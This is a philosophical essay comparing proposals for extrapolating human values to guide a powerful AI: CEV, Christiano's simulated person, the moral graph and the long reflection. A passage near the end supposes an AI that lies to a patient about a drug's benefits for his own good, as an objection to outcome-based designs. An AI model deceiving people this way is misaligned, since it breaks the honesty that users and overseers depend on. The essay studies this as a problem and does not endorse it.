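Arguments might affect people as the illness affected Petra. *The Meaning of Right* (Yudkowsky, 2008) treats our present values as an approximation to the morality we would have if we had heard all the arguments, so far as such an extrapolation is coherent. A reader, Marcello, asked why it should be coherent even for one person. The order in which a person heard the arguments, or their mood at the time, could influence which ones they came to trust. Someone torn between two duties might decide differently after a cup of coffee. A person might end up with any of several sets of values, or never stop changing their mind.

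Wei Dai agreed, noting that few possible computations give the same answer regardless of the order of their inputs. He saw no reason to think that human morality is one of them. He imagined a hostile superintelligence that could devise an argument to convert someone to a particular morality and make him ignore all later objections. If it could convert someone else to a different morality in the same way, promising to let both hear every argument would not lead them to the same values.

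One reply is that sensitivity to order is a mistake, which better reasoning would remove. This is right about beliefs. By the rules of probability, someone who learns facts $A$ and $B$ should end up equally confident in a hypothesis $H$ whichever she learnt first:

$$P(H \mid A, B) = P(H \mid B, A)$$

But there is no comparable rule for revising values. A comment on Habryka's *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) describes a man who values the feeling of heat in his mouth but doesn't know that it can come from either temperature or spice. When he finds out, he might go on valuing hot soup, chillies, both or neither. He could ask which he would have valued had he always known the difference, or split his preference between them, but knowing the difference doesn't settle how he should choose. If he is eating a curry when he finds out, that may be enough to decide what he goes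 on to value.

Yudkowsky answered that a well-designed AI should act only where the results agree. He also asked whether Wei Dai thought people could reach any conclusion at all, depending on the order in which they heard the arguments, or whether most orders would lead to a few clusters of conclusions. Wei Dai thought there might be no clusters, but he also worried about what would follow if there were. Nobody designed human minds to hear every possible argument, so the conclusion that most paths lead to could be an accident, and perhaps a horrifying one, such as voluntary extinction. So even if every path led a person to the same values, she would need some other reason to think those values were good.

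More than a decade later, another reader of *The Meaning of Right* defended a version of CEV that accepts path dependence. He imagined a thousand copies of Paul Christiano living together in comfort until a large majority agreed on a plan for the universe. He expected slightly different versions of this process to reach very different plans, but he would be fairly happy with one picked at random. Yudkowsky had similarly accepted in 2004 that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different stable results.

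This defence works only if nearly all the results are acceptable, and the two-value model shows how that could be true. Petra's paths lead to different answers about the cousin, but she gives cruelty no weight on either path, because she gave it none to begin with and the illness didn't add any. Similarly, Carlsmith's idealised selves might disagree about a lot and still all reject torturing cats. A range of results is much more worrying if some paths lead to a value the person would now find appalling.

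### Would the Romans have come round?

History can seem to offer evidence if the last two thousand years are treated as a long extrapolation. People who don't want a powerful AI to fix today's values permanently often ask what the world would be like if the ancient Romans had fixed theirs. In one online exchange, a critic replied that a Roman would have considered that outcome a great success. A defender of CEV answered that Roman values would not have survived reflection, and that a Roman who fixed them would be like a five-year-old making a binding choice of career. The defender would happily fix the Romans' extrapolated values, because he expected these to be much the same as anyone else's.

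The critic objected that history is very unlike a person thinking. Suppose one country conquers another, and a century later the descendants of the conquered people share the conquerors' values. We can't infer from this whether their great-grandparents would have adopted those values after reflection, because the great-grandparents never changed their minds. They died, and their descendants grew up under different laws and teachers.

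The objection is convincing about most historical change. Modern Italians disapprove of slavery partly because of conquests, new religions and changes in how people make a living, and no ancient Roman experienced more than a small part of this. History would be better evidence of convergence if unconnected societies had repeatedly reached the same conclusion after arguing about it. If ten countries condemn slavery because one empire imposed its law on the other nine, their agreement is closer to one observation than to ten.

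Roman slavery also gives some evidence that values don't converge easily. Many Romans were freed slaves or their descendants, and many had reason to fear enslavement, yet they mostly seem not to have thought slavery wrong. Many centuries later, white Americans who were in no danger of enslavement campaigned to abolish slavery.

This is difficult to explain as a simple lack of information. In the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky considered a father who wants his daughter circumcised, and proposed giving him full knowledge of both lives she could lead. A reader pointed out that women who have had the procedure often perform it on others. Yudkowsky replied that these women don't know the true difference between the two lives because they have lived only one. A Roman freedman, by contrast, had lived both as a slave and as a free man. He still lacked many arguments that later abolitionists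 used, and if he owned slaves, he had an interest in not looking for any. His example suggests that experience and ordinary thought were not enough to make him oppose slavery, but it can't show what he would have concluded after a thousand years of study.

Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to bridge gaps in values as wide as the one between Archimedes and the modern world. He leaves open whether Archimedes could bridge that gap by reflecting in isolation. If he could, reflection would be enough and the accidents of history would matter less. If he first had to live among people who already rejected slavery, the values he reached would depend on which people the procedure placed him with. If a designer gave him twenty-first-century companions and he came to agree with them, the designer would learn little about Archimedes.

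The choice of starting material can produce agreement in the same way. If a procedure extrapolated only the mental machinery that all humans share, a Roman and a modern Italian would get the same result because the procedure ignored their differences. If it started from everything that each of them valued, they might get different results. The critic in the Roman exchange suspected that designers could easily build a procedure that always returned modern liberal values.

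### What a dictator would want

In 2026, people argued about Vladimir Putin, a harder case than Archimedes. Habryka, who writes on LessWrong, claims that even Putin would probably want a fairly good world if he no longer had to defend his position, could learn any fact he wished and could choose to become wiser. Habryka would rather extrapolate his own values than Putin's, but he thinks a universe that followed Putin's extrapolated values would be far better than an empty one, or one that followed the extrapolated values of some other mammal or of a present-day language model left to itself.

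In his main argument, Habryka distinguishes what rulers want from what they must do to stay in power. An autocrat who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and fake elections, whether or not he enjoys it. If he were completely secure, these reasons for cruelty would disappear. He would still have friends, people he loved and a sense of beauty much like everyone else's. Habryka grants that such a man might torture a hated enemy, Bob, for ever, but thinks only a much rarer kind of mind would fill the universe with copies of Bob to torture them too.

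A reply published about three weeks later argues that security would not make everyone kind. Its best argument is that a person's character tends to preserve itself. People who care about others may use new powers to become more caring, but people who don't care have no reason to make themselves care. The reply guesses that 5 to 50 per cent of people would still want others to suffer after gaining knowledge, security and the power to change themselves, and that the share is higher among the powerful. Habryka's confidence of over 90 per cent in Putin's case is also a guess.

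The reply also illustrates Petra's problem with the example of Hitler. If he first gained a perfect knowledge of economics and psychology, he might discover that Jews had not caused the things he blamed them for, and be embarrassed. If he first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before learning anything, for fear that learning would make him more like his enemies. One reader objected that it would be pointless to make a hatred permanent if it served some further goal and rested on a mistake. That is true, but Hitler would not yet know that he was mistaken.

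Several of these disagreements are about how much the procedure may change a person's character. Reflection alone could remove hatred that depends on a false belief. But one reader of Habryka's essay doubted that anyone could separate a tyrant's cruelty from his competence. Stalin prevented palace coups through his paranoia, and without it he would not have been quite the same man. If fifty years of security made such a ruler trusting, that would be self-development. Another reader pointed out that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal as the checks on their power disappeared. This counts against the idea that power calms people down, although none of these rulers was as safe as the thought experiment supposes.

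Other kinds of cruelty may not depend on fear or on a factual mistake. Some people enjoy dominating others. A zealot who learns that there is no God may still believe that a just world would have sinners in torment, and be pleased that he can now arrange it himself. A man who hates Bob, and sees that thinking further would make him gentler towards Bob, has by his present standards a reason to avoid thinking further. Reflection alone is unlikely to make such men kinder. A procedure that also cultivated their sympathy might do better, and one of Habryka's readers suspected that some versions of CEV would turn Putin into a saint, depending on which kinds of understanding grew, by how much and in what order. But a contented sadist, unlike Fred, has no wish to be rid of his hatred. If the men did not want to become more sympathetic, the kind values they ended up with would come largely from whoever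 chose the procedure.

Habryka uses an argument that doesn't require anyone to become kinder. He writes that the ideal source of beef is a mass of muscle and fat cells with no feelings, and that a ruler who wanted admirers or victims for some purpose would likewise end up with highly specialised minds that probably could not suffer. A reader replied that the same reasoning should apply to the happy people whom the ruler is supposed to create. If he wants them only for company, they may feel no happiness either. The optimistic conclusion therefore requires the ruler to care about other people for their own sake, as he presumably does about his friends, and to extend this care to people he has never met.

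Some of the dispute is not about character change. Several readers thought that a ruler with a powerful AI would never examine his values, and would use any extra intelligence to get more of what he already wanted. That is a reason not to give him the AI, but it doesn't show what extrapolating his values would produce. Others disagreed about how to weigh suffering. One would prefer no future to a newly created paradise in which a single person was tortured for as long as physics allowed. He could accept all of Habryka's predictions and still reject the conclusion.

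### How far kind people might differ

Two kind people might also end up with very different values. Some writers fear that an AI with slightly wrong values would create a worthless world, because they think small differences between goals become enormous when a powerful mind pursues each goal to the limit. Carlsmith asks in response how much human values differ from one another, and why the same argument should not apply to them. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, so their values are probably closer to each other than to an AI's, but nobody has shown that they are close enough for the argument not to apply.

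Scott Alexander compares moral theories to railway lines that share a track through the middle of a city. Passengers following the red and green lines agree about every station on the shared track, and discover their disagreement only when the lines separate.

Suppose two sisters, Irena and Vera, inherit 100 hectares to divide between orchards and marsh. Irena gives orchards a weight of 0.6 and marsh 0.4, and Vera's weights are the other way round. If each extra hectare of either kind matters less than the one before, Irena might value $x$ hectares of orchard and $y$ of marsh at

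$$0.6 \ln x + 0.4 \ln y.$$

Irena would then choose 60 hectares of orchard and 40 of marsh, and Vera would choose the reverse. Irena would hardly mind if Vera's plan were chosen, because it is as good for her as dividing about 92 hectares exactly as she likes.

Now suppose each additional hectare counts as much as the one before. Irena would plant orchards on all the land and Vera would flood all of it, and Vera's plan would be worth only two-thirds as much to Irena as her own. If the sisters also reflected as Petra does, each giving all the weight to her heavier value, Vera's plan would be worth nothing to Irena. Their starting weights don't change across the three cases, so how far apart they end up depends on whether reflection preserves people's taste for a mixture of good things.

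In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky is hopeful that people would come to agree on values, though not that all possible minds would. If three people find a pie and argue over how to share it, it will occur to each of them that everyone could have a third. He thinks many disagreements that appear to be about values might disappear with enough knowledge and time, and that many of the rest would be as harmless as a disagreement about pizza toppings. One of Habryka's readers was less sure that human psychology is so uniform, because natural selection can preserve different types within a species. Psychopaths, for example, may prosper while they are rare and nobody knows how to deal with them, but do badly once they become common.

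Perhaps people don't need to agree if they can trade. Suppose Irena now cares only about orchards and Vera only about marsh. Each owns 25 hectares of hillside, where only fruit trees do well, and 25 of wet meadow, which suits only a marsh. If Irena swaps her meadow for Vera's hillside, Irena can have 50 hectares of orchard and Vera 50 of marsh, twice what each could have had alone. Because their values differ so much, neither gives up anything she wants. In a universe with enough resources for everyone, people with very different idealised values might similarly all get most of what they wanted.

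Trade works less well when people care about what happens on each other's land. If Vera thought orchards were an abomination, Irena would have to pay her to tolerate them, and Vera might threaten to flood the hillside to make Irena pay more. Habryka's critics add that clever people won't necessarily cooperate, because the best strategy depends on who else is bargaining, and a few belligerent people can make it much harder for the rest to form a peaceful coalition. What each side gets from a bargain also depends on what it brings. Irena and Vera did well because they started with equal shares, but a six-month-old infant and the cows in the wet meadow have nothing to trade.

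## What an extrapolation procedure must assume about value change

An infant has nothing to trade, so it will get a share of the future only if somebody sets one aside before the bargaining begins. Designers make that decision when they choose whom to extrapolate. They have to make several others before a procedure can return any values at all:

1. Whose minds does it start from, and in what state?
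2. Which changes may it make to them?
3. In what order does it make these changes?
4. Do people change alone or together?
5. When does it stop?
6. What happens if people's results disagree?
7. What happens if the present self can't understand the result?

An extrapolation procedure makes assumptions about value change even where its designers set no rule. Suppose a clinic scans a man's brain in the week his wife leaves him. Without a rule about the starting state, the procedure will begin with a man who thinks marriage is a trap, and he may reason very carefully from there. The designers could instead average several scans from the past five years, but that would treat his bitterness as a passing mood, when he may have learnt something from it. Similarly, a procedure with no rule about order still has to give people their new facts and new patience in some order, and for someone like Petra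 the order decides the result.

The answers also affect one another. If a procedure allows only reflection, the person keeps judging each step by her present standards, so it can run for a long time fairly safely. If it also changes her character, she may lose those standards after a few steps, and the designers need to stop it earlier or add an outside check.

### Coherent extrapolated volition in 2004

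Yudkowsky starts with everyone now alive. Under his four conditions, the AI models how they would develop together as well as reflect. It doesn't need to predict any individual exactly. If it were 99 per cent sure that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated humanity would support a measure, that might be enough to act on.

Yudkowsky would accept a rule under which the AI keeps extrapolating until people's medium-distance wishes agree with one another and don't conflict with objections from their more distant selves. If they never agree, the AI could try extrapolating in one other order. If that also failed, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in this sense, and stop.

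If this rule ignored the objections of distant selves, it could act on a temporary agreement. Suppose a fishing town and a farming town would both want a dam after ten modelled years, but the fishing town would bitterly regret it after thirty. An AI that looked only ten years ahead would build the dam.

Yudkowsky wanted recommendations to weaken with distance from the present much faster than warnings do. He gives no formula, but suppose each step away from the present halves the force of a recommendation and reduces the force of a warning by a tenth. After five steps, a recommendation keeps $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$ of its force and a warning keeps $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the fishermen of thirty years from now could stop a dam but could hardly get one built.

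Within two days of writing this, he changed his mind about where the rule belonged. If the first procedure required broad compromise before anything could change, people who wanted to abolish that requirement would have to compromise about abolishing it. He decided that the rule might suit a world people had already chosen to live in, but that a strong enough agreement should be able to rewrite the first procedure entirely. Extrapolated humanity could replace it with a legislature, another kind of AI or something nobody has thought of yet. Even if the first procedure included the rule that warnings count for more, extrapolated humanity could drop that rule too, so it would protect present people only until the first rewrite.

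Other safeguards let the AI or the programmers stop the process. If people's wishes turn out to be too unpredictable or contradictory, the AI must leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. A Last Judge might look at the outcome and approve or reject it. The programmers may switch the AI off but may not steer it. If their first version fails, they may try others, up to about three in all, and Yudkowsky thinks a team that needs more is incompetent. Choosing among three versions gives the programmers $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future, whereas choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits.

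To decide what to do about results that nobody can understand, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and asks what advice he and they could give each other. Both sides might agree to extrapolate everyone to medium distance, where people could still understand the result with enough teaching. He would let those medium-distance selves decide whether to go further. He could accept handing the world over to a volition nobody understands, but only for a reason people could understand. This again relies on approval at each step, so it works only if the medium-distance selves' values haven't drifted.

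None of these rules guarantees a kind result. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about fairness. The other 80 per cent might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings inside it, since no voter would be a victim. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to write a prohibition into the first procedure.

### The later wording

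Arbital's later version replaces the wish to be a better person with perfect self-knowledge and either better self-control or a better ability to modify oneself. The 2004 procedure reduces Fred's hatred because he wishes to be free of it. In Arbital's version, Fred decides whether to use his new abilities to change his hatred. A man who is proud of his grudges could use the same abilities to make sure he never forgives anyone.

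The later wording also leaves out growing up together. If designers took it literally, each person would change alone, and the AI would compare their wishes only at the end. The condition that people consider all the arguments would expose them to other people's arguments, but not to years of living with those people. Two estranged brothers might each hear the other's case in full and remain enemies, though sharing a house for a winter would have reconciled them.

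Arbital is more explicit about whose values to start from. It includes every living human, even infants and remote peoples who have never heard of AI, because they will have to live in the resulting future and it would be unfair to ignore them for being powerless. It leaves out cows and other animals because, if people ought to care about them, people who knew more and had thought longer should come to do so and could protect them. The extrapolated wishes of cows might be terrible, and including them from the start might be an irreversible mistake.

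A commenter on the page replied that other starting points also have defenders. One could weight people by their present influence, or count future generations or everyone who has ever lived. If the purpose is to stop people from fighting over the AI, equal votes are an odd choice, because almost every researcher, investor and regulator would lose influence.

Where different people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI should leave the matter alone if it can. If it can't, it should look for an option that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind. One person's wishes can also conflict. Suppose a woman prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Arbital suggests working out what she would ask for if someone explained that her preferences are circular. If her answer would vary wildly with the wording of the explanation, the AI should fall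 back on something simpler, such as whatever she would pick from all three at once. A designer could treat path dependence the same way, by extrapolating only as far as different routes lead to the same answer.

Bargaining can go wrong much more seriously. A parliament of extrapolated people needs a rule for what happens if its members can't agree, and Bostrom's original version gave each member a random chance of becoming dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of members want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth

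$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01,$$

which is worse than nothing, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly everything in return for not holding it. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits the objection to Thomas Cederborg. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, potentially including himself, isn't clever enough to implement CEV.

The page also suggests a check against a selfish majority. The AI extrapolates everyone, then asks the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors to approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject this result too, the AI shuts down. The 2004 procedure changed Fred's character only because he wished it, whereas the second extrapolation here leaves out a ruthless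 woman's ruthless part whether or not she minds.

Somebody may also need to check the result for programming errors, but anyone who sees it will be tempted to change it. Arbital therefore describes a check by a single volunteer who can answer only 1 or 0. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing beyond the answer.

### A simulated person who decides how to continue

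Bostrom calls this general approach, in which designers specify a way of finding the goal instead of the goal itself, indirect normativity. *Positive Alignment* counts CEV as an early example. In a 2012 sketch, Christiano tried to do the same thing mathematically, starting from one person.

The designers first collect detailed records of her brain and define her as the mathematical model that best accounts for them. They then define a simple virtual room in which this modelled person has ample time and an extremely powerful computer. She can think, read, run experiments, copy herself or build a society of advisers. When she is ready, she writes down a rule that scores possible futures, and the AI's goal is to bring about a future that scores highly. The AI need not run the simulation, because it can estimate her answer, as a mathematician might estimate a sum too long to work out.

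The designers choose whose brain to record and on which day, but the person recorded makes most of the remaining choices. The procedure lets her begin in different ways. A careful engineer might make six copies of herself, forbid them to alter their feelings, and ask each to attack the others' conclusions. A more impatient person might first raise her own intelligence and let the smarter version plan the rest.

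The procedure therefore relies heavily on the recorded person's first few decisions, which she makes with ordinary human judgement. If she drifts later, only the precautions she took at the beginning can stop her. The people outside have no vote, and recording a different person might have led to a very different future. She writes instructions for everybody, whereas someone in Gloor's house by the lake has much the same freedom but writes down her own values.

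### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interview people about their values and then ask them which values are wiser, rather than modelling anyone's future self.

On one definition, a value is a set of things that a person making a choice looks for because they matter in themselves. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may check that it is open and hope that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the hope expresses a value. To identify people's values, a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 asks what they would attend to when answering a difficult question, and puts the answer on a card for them to correct. If someone begins with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made in their own life.

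GPT-4 then writes stories in which a character moves from one card's value to another's, and participants say whether the character became wiser. One value is wiser than another in a given situation if someone who has learnt to choose by it no longer needs the other one there, because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against something else. For example, a father who used to look for ways to make his son obey may realise that obedience mattered to him mostly as a sign that his son would manage on his own, and now look for what makes the boy want to finish things. If a majority agrees that such a move is a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one in a moral graph.

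Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent of participants got a card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows.

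To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them. It gives a value credit for each arrow pointing at it, and more credit if the arrow comes from a value that itself ranks highly. Suppose most participants think value B is wiser than A, and a few who know the subject well have persuaded others that C is wiser than B. In a simple version with the usual setting, in which a value passes on 85 per cent of its credit, the three receive credit in the ratio

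$$1 : (1 + 0.85) : (1 + 0.85 \times 1.85) \approx 1 : 1.85 : 2.57.$$

C comes first even if far more people voted for the step from A to B. Something like this happened with the question about abortion. Among 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was what the researchers called "Informed Autonomy". It rose to the top of the PageRank order as they added more participants' judgements, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

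The same feature makes the graph sensitive to a few arrows near the top. If participants accept one bad step from C to D, all the credit that led to C passes to D. An arrow from C back to A would close a circle and leave the three values exactly equal. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small circle and ignored its arrows. They also left out conflicts that no wiser value resolved, about 4 per cent of cases, and would let the AI use its discretion in those.

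About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, after seeing one neighbouring value that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. Participants also rated the process higher than separate, similar samples of Americans rated a method in which people vote on one another's written comments. These ratings are good evidence that people found the process fair, but much weaker evidence that the winning values are wise. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Asking other participants about the same change in reverse, with an equally sympathetic story, would be a useful test.

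The graph can include self-development, since the father in the example may have become more patient along the way. But participants judge such changes without going through them. Klingefjord and colleagues report that people can do this, and for many values they probably can. It is harder to see how they could judge a change like Bill's. Someone bored by quartets can read that Bill became wiser when he came to love them, and either believe it or vote no.

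They hope that a superintelligence could add arrows of its own and let people check each one. Checking each step may not be enough to protect people's values, however, since Gandhi could also inspect every pill. They also concede that the graph may do badly in situations where no human has yet become wise. *Positive Alignment* describes *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), later work by Edelman and colleagues, as arguing for aligning AI models, organisations and social institutions together, with accounts of value that include people's practices and roles.

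### Reflection by living people

Humanity could also do the reflecting itself instead of asking a machine to predict the result. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, in which people first make themselves safe from catastrophe and then take as long as they need to work out what to do before doing anything irreversible. When someone asked Yudkowsky in 2004 why humanity shouldn't improve itself, he replied that he saw CEV as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. He expected direct voting to take over as people became wise enough that their decisions no longer conflicted so badly with what they would want on reflection.

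Letting people actually develop, instead of modeling how they would, removes several difficulties. Designers don't have to ask whether a model of Bill contains whatever allows him to learn to hear music, because Bill himself goes to the concerts. Aneri's later self exists and has to do the job. If people reach a conclusion that would astonish us, they will at least have lived through the steps that led to it. Designers also avoid the risk of creating conscious models. Yudkowsky would rule such models out, but he worries that this restriction could bias the results.

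But living people's values may drift. Arbital gives this as a reason not to define the right answer as whatever civilisation will think in a thousand years. By then, people might have modified their brains and accidentally made themselves blissful and indifferent to everything else. A powerful AI would also influence what they came to think, even if it was only supposed to wait for their answer. And unless people stop ageing, most of those who finish a long reflection will not have been there when it started, so their conclusions may show no more about us than modern Italians' opinions show about the Romans.

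The opposite danger is ending the reflection too early. A government with a powerful AI could make its present values permanent, perhaps because it feared they would drift. Preventing this would take an authority strong enough to stop any group from doing something irreversible. That authority would have to decide which actions count as irreversible, and these might include settling another solar system or teaching children that all outsiders are damned.

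The two dangers also make it difficult to know when to stop. Suppose another century of reflection would improve the expected value of humanity's eventual decision by a fraction $g$, but carries a probability $r$ that somebody fixes worthless values for good. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$(1-r)(1+g) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad g > \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If the risk is 2 per cent, a century of reflection must improve the decision by slightly more than 2 per cent to be worthwhile. Reflection might achieve this easily in early centuries but hardly at all in later ones. But estimating $g$, the size of the improvement, requires a standard for better decisions, and people will use the standard they hold at the time, which may already have drifted.

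The four procedures answer the seven questions as follows:

| Choice | CEV (2004) | Christiano's simulated person | Moral graph | Long reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting minds | Everyone alive, as the AI models them | One recorded person | Participants as they are | Everyone alive, later their descendants |
| Allowed changes | Knowledge, faster thought, the character growth people wish for | Whatever she chooses | Moves that most participants judge to be gains in wisdom | Whatever people do and society permits |
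| Order | Open, with perhaps one alternative | Her choice | None, because the graph joins separate steps | The course of events |
| Company | Together | Alone, unless she creates others | Apart, but judging one another's values | Together |
| Stopping | When wishes agree and distant selves don't object | When she gives her answer | When the survey closes | When people think they are ready |
| Disagreement | The AI leaves options open or shuts down | No rule for other people's views | The graph omits the conflict | Argument, votes and bargains |
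| Incomprehensible results | Mostly warnings, with a possible Last Judge | No check from outside | People check each new arrow | People may grow into understanding |

### Doing without an endpoint

Each of these procedures eventually returns an answer, even if people can revise it later. *Positive Alignment* doubts that human flourishing must lead to a coherent endpoint. People's preferences, identities and values keep changing with their circumstances, their age and the technology around them. What helps a child flourish may not help an adult, and what helps during scarcity may not help during plenty. If an AI worked out a man's idealised values when he was thirty and still acted on them when he was seventy, it would be serving the man he used to be. The paper calls for AI systems that keep adjusting to people as they change, in directions the people themselves choose.

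This approach also gives growth some value beyond the conclusions it leads to. One measure that *Positive Alignment* proposes is whether an AI's help leaves a person better able to manage without it. By this measure, an AI that taught a widower who had never learnt to cook to make six dishes for himself would do better than one that ordered his dinner every night, even if he were perfectly satisfied with the orders. Similarly, a procedure that predicted Bill's eventual taste and played quartets in his flat would give him the music but deprive him of the year in which he would have learnt to appreciate it.

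A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can answer that it was never meant to make people's personal choices for them. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave people's options open where their future decisions are unpredictable. He hopes that humanity would choose a small number of background rules that people could learn and understand, without arranging the details of their lives. One present background rule is that people grow old, weaken and die, and he would like to see a different one.

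The defender can also say that doing without an endpoint doesn't avoid the seven choices, because an AI has to make them again every day. *Positive Alignment* suggests that an assistant with a long memory could put a person's long-term projects and considered values ahead of her impulses. Suppose a woman tells her assistant in January to keep her working on her novel, and in June she says she would rather grow vegetables. If this is an impulse, the assistant should remind her about the novel. If she has changed, it should help her order seeds. To tell the difference, it has to extrapolate, on a small scale, what she would want on reflection.

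The reply is right about this, but a small extrapolation is easier to correct. If the assistant is wrong about June, the woman can tell it so in July or switch to one that simply follows instructions. According to the paper, people should keep that option. She might not have that chance with a superintelligence that had already reshaped the world. *Positive Alignment* is mainly about many AI systems serving many people and purposes, and its approach is most convincing while mistakes can still be reversed.

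### Limits that wishes cannot override

*Position* objects instead that CEV is "volitional all the way down". If humanity's extrapolated wishes define the right answer, nothing else can show that those wishes are wrong. Designers would also have to solve the whole problem of extrapolation before the AI had any standard to follow. The paper proposes that an AI aim for competence, which includes solving a person's actual problem, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If the AI can't find an acceptable way to help, it can refuse.

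A limit works differently from a value the AI weighs against others. Suppose exaggerating a drug's benefits would persuade a patient to keep taking it and so make him healthier. An AI that counted honesty as worth 5 points would exaggerate if doing so added more than 5 points of health. An AI that treated honesty as a limit would look for the most helpful true thing to say. *Position* warns that any system judged purely by outcomes would discover such beneficial lies. An AI that felt sure of what its patient would want on reflection would have the same reason to lie.

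A CEV defender would first answer that the people who write the limits may be wrong. In 2004 a questioner was uncomfortable that CEV put rights to a vote, and Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn of an inalienable right only from people who believe in it. Writing his own list of ten rights into the first procedure would impose his views on everyone else, and he expected at least three of the ten to be wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would write a bill of rights into the successor, perhaps one that bound later generations even if they changed their minds. A short list is safer, because if each rule independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a list of ten is entirely right about 35 per cent of the time and a list of three about 73 per cent.

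*Position* replies that its limits depend on something other than opinion. Accuracy depends on the facts, honesty depends on what the AI itself represents as true, and one can observe whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This is a good answer to the charge that the limits only record somebody's taste, but testing whether an AI has been honest doesn't show whether honesty should outweigh everything else. The paper grants that relying on external standards is itself a choice that comes from a particular tradition. It also describes its limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to meet. A CEV defender can call this a short-range extrapolation that two people have carried out on everybody's behalf.

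The proposed limits also wouldn't rule out the worst outcome that Yudkowsky admits is possible. A law that let everyone torture the conscious beings inside their computers could be perfectly predictable and apply equally to every citizen, and an AI could help enforce it without lying. *Position* keeps separate safety limits for requests that are lawful but harmful, and these might prevent it if the people who wrote them had considered that a computer program can suffer. The contributors' vote that Arbital describes could prevent it even if no one had foreseen it, unless the contributors also turn out to be selfish.
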